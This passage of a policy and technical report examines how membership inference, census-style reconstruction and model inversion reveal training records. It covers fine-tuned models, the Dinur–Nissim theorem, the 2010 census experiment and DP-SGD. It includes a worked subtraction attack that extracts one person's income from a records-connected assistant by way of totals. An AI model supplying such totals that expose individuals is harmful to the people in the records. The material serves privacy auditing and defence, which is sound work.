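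When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the detection rate was also much higher for short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site (52%) than for scientific papers (5.5%). Official forms are short and formulaic too, so they may be easier to detect than the overall rate of 3.8% suggests.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning leaves a much clearer trace. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a passage was in the training data by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, so there is no need to train separate reference models. The test uses only the words that the fine-tuned model still fails to predict, and measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the probability of each. For passages in the training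 data, the increases tend to outweigh the decreases.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. A test for whether a passage was used in training caught 66.3% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and 14.0% at 0.1%. The method of fine-tuning strongly affected the results. On news articles, the test caught 99.0% of the training passages when the researchers retrained all 7 billion weights of a model, but only 17.6% when they trained an adapter instead. With GPT-2, the respective figures were 82.6% and 1.5%.

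It is therefore easier to prove that a record was used when an agency retrains a whole model on its case files than when a company pretrains on the web, but the claimants' information is also more exposed. Training an adapter instead protects the claimants better, but it also makes it harder to prove that an agency used files it had no right to use.

### What a hit is worth

How far to trust a hit also depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. If that share is *m*, the chance that a hit is right is

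(true positive rate × *m*) ÷ (true positive rate × *m* + false positive rate × (1 − *m*))

Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 people with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of them were in the training data, the test flags 5 of those 100 people and 99 of the other 9,900, so a hit is right about 5% of the time. If half were in the data, it flags 250 people correctly and 50 wrongly, and a hit is right about 83% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for the published tests:

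| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Hit is right if 1% were members | Hit is right if half were members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 1% | 4.8% | 83.3% |
| Banaei and colleagues, one copy in pretraining | 3.8% | 1% | 3.7% | 79.2% |
| Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2 retrained on Wikipedia text | 66.3% | 1% | 40.1% | 98.5% |
| The same model with a stricter threshold | 14.0% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 99.3% |

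An investigator rarely knows what share of the candidate records were used in training, and that may be the point in dispute. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a low false positive rate does not guarantee anything about an individual finding, and proposes limiting the proportion of flagged records that are flagged wrongly. When Banaei and colleagues applied a 5% limit of this kind, their basic score identified none of the inserted documents, even when half the candidates had been used in training. The score that allowed for noise identified about 54 of 4,832.

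For someone curious about Ortiz, *m* is the probability they already gave to Ortiz being on the register. A colleague who thought there was a 50% chance would be 83% sure after a hit from the weak test in the example. No regulator should accuse an agency on that basis, but it may be enough for Ortiz to lose a job.

### Records that resemble each other

A test can also wrongly flag a record because the model was trained on a similar one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned models on news stories that different outlets had published in slightly different versions. They set the test to a 1% false positive rate using models that had seen no version of the story. When they then trained on some versions and tested one they had left out, the test wrongly flagged it 99.7% of the time. The test worked normally on stories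 with no near-copies. Removing the closest copies before training did not help much, because the looser copies still caused false alarms more than 90% of the time.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a company could challenge such evidence in court. An auditor presents a positive result from a membership inference test as proof that the company used a sensitive record. The company then discredits the auditor by showing that the same test also flags similar records it never used.

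Government files contain many near-copies because of annual renewals and the letters that quote them. The same earnings may appear in a tax return, a benefit claim and a census form. Purpose limitation depends on which of these the agency used, but a positive result may show only that the model trained on Ortiz's details, without identifying the source. False positives are less common when the records are worded differently, but when Liu and colleagues used paraphrases instead of near-copies, the false positive rate was still 10%, twice the 5% they had set for the test.

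### Whether anyone can know the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To know how often a test gives false alarms, an investigator must know how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed record. Outsiders cannot find this out because they cannot retrain a large commercial model and do not know what else was in its training data.

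Measuring the false positive rate of a test for training use requires comparable documents that the model was not trained on, and the usual substitutes for these fail. Documents from after the training date differ in topic and style. An author's unpublished drafts also fail, because publishing a text changes what other people write. For example, a model that had never trained on a *Harry Potter* book would still assign a higher probability to the hero's real name than to an invented one, because it had trained on fan pages and encyclopedia articles. The developer can therefore always object that the false positive rate is unknown.

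This argument is convincing for an outsider testing a commercial model, but less so for an official investigating a government agency. An inspector who has the case files and the training code could retrain an adapter with and without the disputed records and measure the false positive rate directly. The retraining need not match the original exactly. When Banaei and colleagues used a comparison run with the same data in a different random order, they kept 92% of the exact comparison's advantage over guessing. But such an inspector can often find out what the agency trained on by reading its documents, so retraining would be worth the trouble mainly if the documents were missing or the inspector suspected they were false.

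### Testing a whole file

An enforcer may need to prove only that the agency used the disability file, not that it used Ortiz's record in particular. Small shifts across many records add up. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. An investigator who had only the published model from before that stage of training would need 87 pairs.

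Stibbe and colleagues added random labels to hospital records, and their model recovered the labels barely better than chance. An advantage that small is nearly useless against one patient, but across many thousands of patients it would be hard to attribute to luck. A model can therefore be almost harmless to each person in a file and still provide good evidence that the agency trained on that file.

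But the comparison records must be of the same kind as the records being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted into the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as part of it in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have corrected the error. An agency could provide a fair comparison by setting aside some files at random before training. DARE UK recommends that secure research environments hold back part of the data and never give it to the research team.

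An agency may have had permission to use most of a file, but not the records of people who refused consent. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes ways to test single documents and whole collections, and to search for suspicious subsets while limiting false discoveries. Even if a test showed that a collection was used in training, Ortiz would not know whether one particular record was. Someone suing over their own record would also need evidence from the agency, such as a document showing that every claim went into the training data.

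### Marker records

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: extraction of long passages, watermarks hidden in the wording of a text, and random markers. A marker works like a sealed lottery ticket. Before an agency gives files to a contractor, an inspector draws a nine-digit number at random, adds it to the files and keeps a dated record of the draw. Later, the inspector measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 others drawn in the same way. If the model did not train on the marker, the chance that it ranks among the ten lowest losses is at most

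10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

The calculation does not require knowing what else was in the training data, but it is valid only if the number was random and did not influence any other text in that data.

There are good reasons to keep fictitious people and false details out of working files. An invented claimant could receive payments or distort the statistics, and an invented resident would add to a town's population. A false detail in a real person's file could affect a decision about them, and accuracy is one of the GDPR's principles. But a marker can be a random reference number, which adds no false information about anyone. The agency could add a different number to each copy it hands out and leave the master file unchanged. Evidence that a model was trained on one of these numbers would then identify the copy and the purpose for which the agency released it, even if the same earnings appeared in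 three different files.

A contractor who expected markers could delete them before training, and markers in outgoing copies would not reveal that an agency had secretly trained on its master file. Someone independent should randomly choose the markers' numbers and keep a record of them, because an accuser who chose a number after testing the model could pick one that falsely suggested the model had been trained on the marker.

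Some files already contain suitable markers. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use computer-generated random strings, such as shortened web addresses. They took 100 strings from each collection of text and compared each one with 127 new strings of the same type. The test detected every collection that was in the models' training data and flagged none of those that were not. Even a difference in capitalization between the new strings and the originals can cause false alarms.

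Case numbers could serve the same purpose if the agency assigned them at random and used each in only one file. Numbers issued in sequence would not work, because an investigator could not generate equally likely alternatives. A Social Security number would be a poor marker even if it were random, because it appears in many agencies' files and an investigator could not tell from it which file the agency had used.

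### Training logs and access to the developer

Courts have so far managed without these tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), an American copyright case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note this in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* and conclude that membership tests are not enough on their own to prove that a developer used a copyrighted text.

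With a good training log, an auditor can check directly whether a record was used. OLMo's developers published their data and the random seed that fixed its order, so Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct which text the model processed at each step. An agency could keep the same information privately, along with a digital fingerprint of every file and saved copies of the weights. DARE UK recommends storing a snapshot of the software and training pipeline so that auditors can reproduce the model. An auditor could then rerun part of the training and check whether the result closely matched the saved weights.

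An agency could leave an entire training run out of its log. An inspector general, the independent investigator attached to an American federal agency, has a legal right to the agency's records and could compare the log with database access records, computing bills and contracts. If a test of the whole disability file indicated that it had been used in training, but the log did not list it, the inspector would have good reason to question the staff.

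An inspector general should rely first on logs and access, and use tests of whole files to check them. A court that cannot trust the agency's documents would do better with markers than with any other membership test, because it can calculate the false positive rate without trusting either side. A positive result on a single record should count for little without other evidence. Negative results are also weak evidence, especially if the agency trained an adapter or used differential privacy, which limits how well any test can detect one person's record.

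Ortiz has no reference models, no sealed record of markers and no right to search the agency's computers. The law could put the burden of proof on the agency, as the EDPB does when a developer claims that its model is anonymous. A legislature could require agencies to keep complete training logs. If an agency could not produce its log, the law could presume that it trained on the disputed file.

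## Rebuilding records from published statistics and from model outputs

Reconstruction means working back from published statistics or model outputs to the individual records behind them. An outsider could do this by combining a model's answers, even if no single answer contains a record. A training log can show whose files went into the model, but not how much of those files could be reconstructed. Most of the evidence on reconstruction comes from official statistics, where researchers have argued over it for years.

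### How harmless answers add up

Suppose an agency publishes four facts about the three people in a household. Their mean age is 44, their median age is 30, exactly one of them is under 18, and the mean age of the adults is 60.

The overall mean gives a total of 3 × 44 = 132 years. The median is the middle age, so one person is 30. If the youngest is *a* and the oldest is *c*, then

*a* + *c* = 132 − 30 = 102

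The child must be the youngest, because the middle person is 30. That leaves 18 possible pairs of whole-number ages for *a* and *c*, from 0 and 102 to 17 and 85. The adults' ages add up to 2 × 60 = 120, so *c* is 90 and *a* is 12, the only values that fit all four facts.

Even if a careful reviewer had withheld the median, which in a group of three is always someone's exact age, readers could still calculate the child's age as 132 − 120 = 12.

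Agencies can round or alter their figures to make this harder. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be. Take a file of *n* people, each with a secret *d*ᵢ that is either 1 or 0, such as whether person *i* has a disputed claim. An attacker picks any group *q* and asks how many of its members have a 1. The agency's answer *a*(*q*) may be wrong by up to *E*:

|*a*(*q*) − Σ *d*ᵢ| ≤ *E*, where the sum runs over everyone in *q*

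If every answer is within *E* of the true count, an attacker who asks about every possible group can rebuild the whole column with at most 4*E* mistakes. The attacker looks for any column of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true column fits. For the group of people wrongly marked 0, the guessed count is 0 and the true count is the size of the group. Both counts are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to the people wrongly marked 1. With 1,000 claimants and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

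Nobody can ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the error *E* is much smaller than √*n*, the answers for roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups are enough to rebuild nearly the whole column. For 1,000 people, √*n* is about 32, so rounding counts to the nearest 5 would probably not protect them.

The attacker does need to know who is in each group. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes later versions of the attack that work on ordinary cross-tabulations and regression results, but these assume that the attacker already knows everything about everyone except one sensitive fact. Aggregates can also reveal whether someone belongs to a group. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023) recounts how researchers showed in 2008 that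 if they had a person's genome, they could use the published averages of a genetic study to tell whether that person was among the patients. Within weeks, the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such results.

### The 2010 census experiment

The Census Bureau tried to reconstruct records from its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas it maps. Some blocks have only one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These 34 sets count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity, in blocks and in larger areas called tracts. The researchers left out every table about households.

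Each published count is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a very large system of equations with whole-number solutions. Abowd and colleagues used commercial optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied the equations. For each block, they then calculated the most that any other set fitting the tables could differ from theirs. Where this maximum difference was zero, only one list of residents was possible, and anyone could establish that from public data.

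One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 of them Black and four white. Only one set of resident records fits the published tables, and in it the only man in his late sixties is white. Someone who knew his name, address and age could therefore learn his race from the tables.

Only one list of records was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Ages were grouped into 38 bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly two to five years wide after that. Nationally, any two possible lists could differ in at most 20.1% of records. An earlier run without two of the tables had found only one possible list in 65% of blocks, so adding those tables exposed another 14.3 million people.

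The rebuilt file differed slightly from what people had told the Bureau because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables. Overall, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched real answers, but only 74% did in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau had swapped most heavily.

Abowd and colleagues attached names to the rebuilt records by matching them on block, sex and age to lists of named people. They used marketing data bought around 2010 and, as a worst case, the names and details in the census itself. They then checked how often the rebuilt race and ethnicity were right, and compared this with giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity and with guessing in proportion to the block's mix.

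| People tested | Attacker's list | Rebuilt records right | Commonest in block | In proportion to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | Marketing data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone matched | Census details | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed group | Marketing data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed group | Census details | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The most exposed group was about 3.4 million people who lived in blocks with only one possible list of records, had a combination of sex and age band that nobody else in the block shared, and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Using the census details, the attack made guesses about 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million, which is under 1% of the population.

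### What the critics say

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with what chance would produce. In the results then available, 46.48% of rebuilt records matched somebody on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn from the national population, then drew random combinations of age and sex, which matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is correct 77.8% of the time, so chance would produce a full match about 0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9% of the time.

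For the population as a whole, the table supports Ruggles and Van Riper. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identificationAttack* (Francis, 2022) makes a similar point by guessing the majority race, which census tables are supposed to reveal. But guessing fails for people who are unlike their neighbours. In Ruggles and Van Riper's own simulation, random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time in blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau's full-match rate was just over 20%.

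Ruggles and Van Riper answer that 20% is what anyone would get by guessing an exact age within a five-year band. They are probably right, but they concede a good deal by assuming that the tables already supply the band. They also write that anyone can rearrange one set of tables into individual records, with ages given in bands, with near-perfect accuracy. So they and the Bureau largely agree that the tables can be turned into records, but disagree about whether that harms anyone.

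Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that too many different reconstructions fit the published tables. One Wyoming tract had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, living in nine blocks. The tables give their exact ages for the tract but not for each block, so there are 308,880 ways to distribute the ages among the blocks. Muralidhar built ten reconstructions for all 338 men aged 25 to 29 in the tract and matched each reconstruction to a hypothetical list of names. On average, any two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16% of records, and no record got the same name in all ten.

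The Bureau replies that this uncertainty is about single years of age, and that an attacker can match people by age band instead. This reply seems decisive for blocks with only one possible list. It does not help with the men in Muralidhar's tract who share a block, sex and age band with others, because the tables give no way to tell them apart.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could tell a correct match from a wrong one. Ruggles argues that a private investigator hired to check matches would give up after finding that most were wrong. Abowd and colleagues reply that the attacker can concentrate on blocks with a single solution. But a single solution proves only what is in the swapped file, and the marketing data add further errors. The 95.4% in the table counts only people whom the census had found on the block where the marketing data placed them. Only 37% of the marketing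 records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band, and an outsider could not have checked which ones did. A real attacker using those lists would therefore have been wrong much more often than the 95.4% figure implies.

Other researchers ranked rebuilt records by how confident an attacker should be in them. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) found that the top-ranked records were also the most common, which made them the least useful for singling anyone out, and that the ranking missed the rare records.

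*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal a named person's answers. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, answer that a successful attacker has little reason to announce it and that the Census Bureau generally does not confirm suspected breaches. Both points are fair, but neither shows how often such disclosures happen.

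Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, seem to have the balance about right. They dismiss the original attack but accept that the later result for the most exposed group is a real vulnerability, though "arguably not a meaningful risk". But census law protects every respondent whether or not the risk is meaningful, and it protects race as much as illness. The experiment led the Bureau to add random noise to its 2020 tables. A Commerce Department order of 4 June 2026 would bar this method, according to Johnson and Bowen in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*.

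### Leaks and general inferences

In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white alone. Anyone can therefore infer, with 96.7% confidence, that a resident called Jane Doe is white. Abowd and colleagues treat this as a general inference rather than a breach, because it would be just as good if Doe had never answered the census. They count something as a breach only if an attacker could not have inferred it had the person's record been missing.

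Researchers often report how much an attack recovers without comparing it to what the attacker already knew. Francis and Wagner discuss a study that claimed to recover between 73% and 91% of people's movements from anonymous phone counts. The study matched each recovered path to the real path it most resembled, and assumed that an attacker would already know where a person lived and worked. If people spend ten hours a day at home and eight at work, an attacker who knows those two places knows 75% of the path.

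The best-known dispute concerns warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly because of a gene called VKORC1. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues took a model that predicted the dose from other facts about a patient and ran it backwards to work out which version of the gene a patient had. This was the model inversion attack that Veale and colleagues cited. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), the patient data covered age, height, weight, race, some medical history, two genetic markers and the dose that had proved right.

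Suppose the attacker knows a patient's age, height, weight, race and dose, which is 3.1 milligrams a day. The attacker enters everything except the dose into the model three times, once with each variant of the gene. If the model predicts 6, 4.5 and 3 milligrams, the third variant fits best. The attacker also allows for how common each variant is.

Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack was 22% more accurate than guessing from the overall frequency of each variant, and presented it as a threat to the patients' privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in 2016 that the attack relied on the medical link between the gene and the dose. That link holds for everyone who takes warfarin, whether or not they were in the study, so a patient who wants to keep the gene secret has to keep the dose secret too.

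Fredrikson and colleagues' own figures support McSherry. They also ran the attack on patients whose records the model was not trained on, and Francis and Wagner point out that it was only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data. Almost all of the 22% therefore came from general inference. This weakens one of the examples Veale and colleagues used to argue that some models are personal data, though the argument still holds for any model where the attack is much more accurate for people in the training data.

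Attribute inference is the broader term for predicting an unknown fact about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the data. The amount that leaks is the difference between two accuracies:

leak = accuracy for people in the training data − accuracy for similar people outside it

This is a good measure, but like an average extraction rate, it can hide the complete exposure of a few patients. It also understates disclosures about small groups. Jarmin and colleagues describe a hypothetical release showing that all ten Asian Hispanic men aged 43 in one postal area have cancer, which they treat as a prohibited disclosure. But even without one man's record, an attacker could infer from the other nine that he probably had cancer, so the comparison would count most of what the attacker learned as general inference.

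### What carries over to a language model

The same comparison helps sort the results of the 2025 and 2026 memorisation experiments into leaks and general inference. The invented birthdays that Wei and colleagues recovered were leaks, because no general pattern predicts them. The depression diagnoses in Stibbe and colleagues' test were general inference, because the model generated them no more often for patients in its training data than for other patients. The mental health conditions that Tonekaboni and colleagues' model predicted correctly could be either.

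Inversion is easy with a language model because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020) recounts that Fredrikson and two co-authors extended their attack in 2015 to use the confidence scores that some models give with their answers. Token probabilities are scores of this kind. Suppose an agency trains a model on census-like records, and an attacker enters a block, a sex and an age band and reads off the probability of each race. Those probabilities are the model's estimate of the table for that block. The attacker can then change the prompt to produce other tables that the agency never chose to publish.

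Jarmin and colleagues say that a product which accurately supports any number of analyses is mathematically equivalent to releasing the confidential data. A model that anyone can query without limit supports any number of questions, but usually not accurately. If only one woman in her early thirties lives on a block, the true share of each race in that group is 0 or 1, but a model that has learned general patterns will give something close to the mix in similar blocks. It will give the true answer only if it has memorised her record or she is typical of the area. Reconstruction from a model therefore depends heavily on memorisation, unlike reconstruction from the Bureau's tables, which were exact counts of the swapped file.

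The danger from unlimited queries is also limited, because every answer comes from the same weights, and no number of queries can extract more information than those weights contain. A model too small to hold the records cannot answer every question about them accurately. If it could, an attacker could use Dinur and Nissim's method to rebuild records that the model had no room to store.

The danger is greater when an agency connects a model to a database and lets it calculate exact totals. Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss individuals but reports that the 40 claimants on Dana Ortiz's street earn a total of $60,000 a month, and that the 39 without a lodger earn $58,160. Anyone who knows that Ortiz is the one with a lodger can subtract to find that she earns $1,840. Connecting a model to records avoids storing them in the weights, but it makes the answers accurate, as the theorem requires.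 The agency would have to limit or alter the answers, as it would with tables.

Synthetic data raise the same problem. An agency might have its model write thousands of invented case files and share those in place of the real ones. Some may match real people, either because the model memorised them or by coincidence. A match on a short record is weak evidence of memorisation. In Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation, a random age and sex matched somebody on the block more than half the time, and Szep and colleagues' model produced thousands of matching names before it had trained on any hospital records. A repeated Social Security number or a long passage from a case note would be much stronger evidence. The agency should also compare the synthetic files with real records that it kept out of training, and treat a higher match rate with the training records as a warning sign.

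Removing exact copies of real records from a synthetic file would not rule out reconstruction, because an attacker can also compute counts from the file. If enough of these are close to the real counts, the attacker can use them like published tables.

### Which laws depend on the difference

Census law seems to distinguish between disclosing a person's own data and inferring something about them from general patterns. Section 9 protects data "furnished by" a particular person or establishment, and section 8 protects what a respondent reported. A correct guess about Jane Doe based on the make-up of her county discloses nothing that she furnished or reported. CIPSEA is less explicit. Its test is whether someone could reasonably infer a respondent's identity from the data, which a general pattern would not normally allow, but a pattern based on ten people might.

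Tax law also protects some general inferences. Return information includes data that the IRS prepares about a person's liability, so if the IRS used a model to predict a café's tax, the prediction would probably be confidential even if the model had not been trained on the café's returns.

Under the GDPR, a prediction about an identified person can be personal data however the organisation arrived at it. The difference matters more for the model itself, because the EDPB's test is whether anyone could obtain the data of people whose records were used to train it. An agency would have a reasonable case that a model like the warfarin one, with a gap of only 3%, passes this test if it could also show that no individual patient was badly exposed.

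A model that leaks little of its training data can still undermine purpose limitation. The better it is at general inference, the more useful it is for a forbidden purpose, such as ranking benefit claimants for fraud investigations.

### Testing reconstruction on census-like records

Researchers would not need confidential files to test whether reconstruction also works on model outputs. The individual records of the 1950 United States census have been public since 2022. A team could fine-tune one language model on these records, leaving out a random tenth of the people in each small area, and train a second model only on tables calculated from the same records.

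The team would ask both models for thousands of counts in each area, by sex, age band, race and other characteristics, but never about an individual. It would then run the answers through software like the Bureau's, modified to allow for errors, and record how far the models' counts were from the true counts. In an area of 100 people, √*n* is 10, so the attack should work well if the errors are around 1 and probably fail if they are around 30. The team should also increase the number of questions in stages to see whether the rebuilt records keep improving.

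The most informative results are for people who differ from their neighbours, since guessing already works for everyone else. If the first model's answers recover these people's characteristics much better than guessing does, but do not do so for similar people left out of training, then reconstruction also works on model outputs, and reviewing answers one at a time will not protect anyone. If the second model does just as well, the tables made the reconstruction possible, and training on the individual records added little. If neither model beats guessing, direct extraction of memorised records is probably the greater danger. The team should then repeat the test with a model connected to the database, where reconstruction is much more likely to succeed.

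## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a model, so an agency can calculate an upper bound on leakage before anyone attacks the model.

### The definition

Imagine that an agency trains a model on all its case files, and then trains it again on all of them except Dana Ortiz's. Private training adds random noise, so each run could produce many different models, some more likely than others. The training is differentially private if Ortiz's file makes only a limited difference to those probabilities. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the version that most developers use:

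Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *D* is the full set of files, and *D*′ is the same set without one person's file. The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped.
- *M* is the whole training procedure, including its noise, so *M*(*D*) is the model that comes out.
- *S* is any set of possible models, such as all those that would complete Ortiz's case note correctly.
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. At ε = 0, Ortiz's file makes no difference at all. At ε = 2, it can make any outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.
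- δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. Developers often set it below one divided by the number of protected records.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any set of training outcomes, and a smaller ε makes the limit tighter. The limit must hold for every person, even if an attacker already has everyone else's file. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. But the protection is "relative/comparative, not absolute" (National Academies, *Assessing the 2020 Census*, 2023), so it does not prevent inferences about a person from general patterns in the data.

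Later use of the finished model cannot weaken the guarantee, but each new release based on the same files does. If the agency retrains its model every year on the same claimants' records, with ε = 2 each time, simple addition gives ε = 10 after five years.

### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which modifies ordinary training. Each round has six steps:

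1. **Sample a batch.** The software includes each record at random with a fixed probability. With two million files and a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch has about 2,000 files.
2. **Compute each example's gradient.** A gradient lists how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch, but private training needs a separate gradient *g* for each record.
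3. **Clip it.** If the gradient's length ‖*g*‖ is more than a threshold *C*, the software shrinks the gradient to length *C* by dividing it by ‖*g*‖/*C*. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so a threshold of 1 turns it into (0.6, 0.8).
4. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, then adds to each entry a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ*C*. A larger σ gives more privacy.
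5. **Update the weights.** It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and moves the weights a small step, as in ordinary training.
6. **Count the privacy spent.** An accounting program works out the total ε and δ for all the rounds so far.

An unusual record tends to produce a large gradient because the model predicts it badly. Clipping limits how far that record can move the weights, and the noise hides whether it moved them at all. The amount of noise added does not depend on the number of records in the batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average gradient. With *C* and σ both equal to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 0.0005 for a batch of 2,000. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computing power.

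The accounting matters because training takes thousands of rounds. Suppose each round has ε = 0.01 and there are 10,000 rounds. Simple addition gives a total of 100, which protects nobody. But the rounds are unlikely all to leak in the same direction. A theorem called advanced composition gives a lower total for *k* rounds, in return for a small extra allowance δ′:

√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *k*ε(eᵋ − 1)

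With δ′ at one in a million, the total is about 6.3. Modern accounting software calculates even lower totals. It also takes account of the random sampling, since a record left out of a batch cannot leak in that round.

### The limit on membership inference

Suppose a snooper has a test that flags Ortiz's file as training data whenever the model falls in some set *S*. The test's true positive rate is then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*], and its false positive rate is Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]. Putting these into the definition gives

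true positive rate ≤ eᵋ × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test can catch Ortiz's file at most 0.74% of the time, if δ is negligible. Applying the definition to the cases where the test does not flag the file gives another limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e⁻ᵋ × (1 − δ − false positive rate)

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, state both limits in terms of the records a test misses. Whichever is lower applies:

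| ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, which many developers would call reasonable, the guarantee barely limits what an attacker could infer about a record. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the guarantee allows, because it assumes an attacker who knows every other record. But an agency that relies on attacks falling short is again relying on experiments rather than the proof.

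Differential privacy makes the most difference when an agency fine-tunes a model. The test by Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3% of the passages used to retrain GPT-2, at a 1% false positive rate. With ε = 2 for each passage, no test could identify more than 7.4% on average at that rate. For text that appeared once in the pretraining data, the basic test by Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8%, even without differential privacy. But that 3.8% is an average for one test, while the 7.4% limit applies to every test and every record.

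The same inequality limits extraction. If a model trained without Ortiz's file would output Ortiz's exact earnings with probability 0.1%, training on the file at ε = 2 can raise that to at most 0.74%. The limit is much looser for facts that are easy to guess. If the model would name the right diagnosis 40% of the time without the file, the limit after training on it is 92%.

### The unit of privacy

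The unit of privacy is what the guarantee protects, such as a text sequence, a record or all the data about one person. Two models trained with the same ε can give people very different levels of protection if their units differ.

Suppose the unit is a sequence of text and Ortiz appears in ten of them. To compare training with and without Ortiz, remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e², so ten removals can change it by

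e² × e² × … × e² = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 2 for one sequence becomes ε = 20 for Ortiz's ten sequences. The limit on the true positive rate then multiplies the false positive rate by e^20, or about 485 million. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the true positive rate. δ also grows, from 1.1 in ten billion to about 0.8%, because each additional sequence multiplies the δ accumulated from the earlier ones.

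The model might still reveal nothing about Ortiz, but the general rule no longer guarantees it. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that tighter group limits exist for DP-SGD, so an agency should calculate the limit for its own training run.

The agency could aim for ε = 2 per person by setting ε = 0.2 per sequence, but this requires much more noise. Making the person the unit of privacy is usually better. The software samples people, averages the gradients from each person's documents and clips the average, so ten documents about Ortiz can move the weights no further than one document could.

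A Social Security number connects a person's government files more reliably than an email address does, but many files concern several people. Ortiz's claim mentions a lodger, whose own housing claim may mention Ortiz. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss the same problem with emails. If the agency assigns each email only to its sender, the guarantee may not cover a secret that also appears in emails the person received. The alternative is to assign each document to everyone involved and discard enough documents that nobody appears in more than a fixed number of them.

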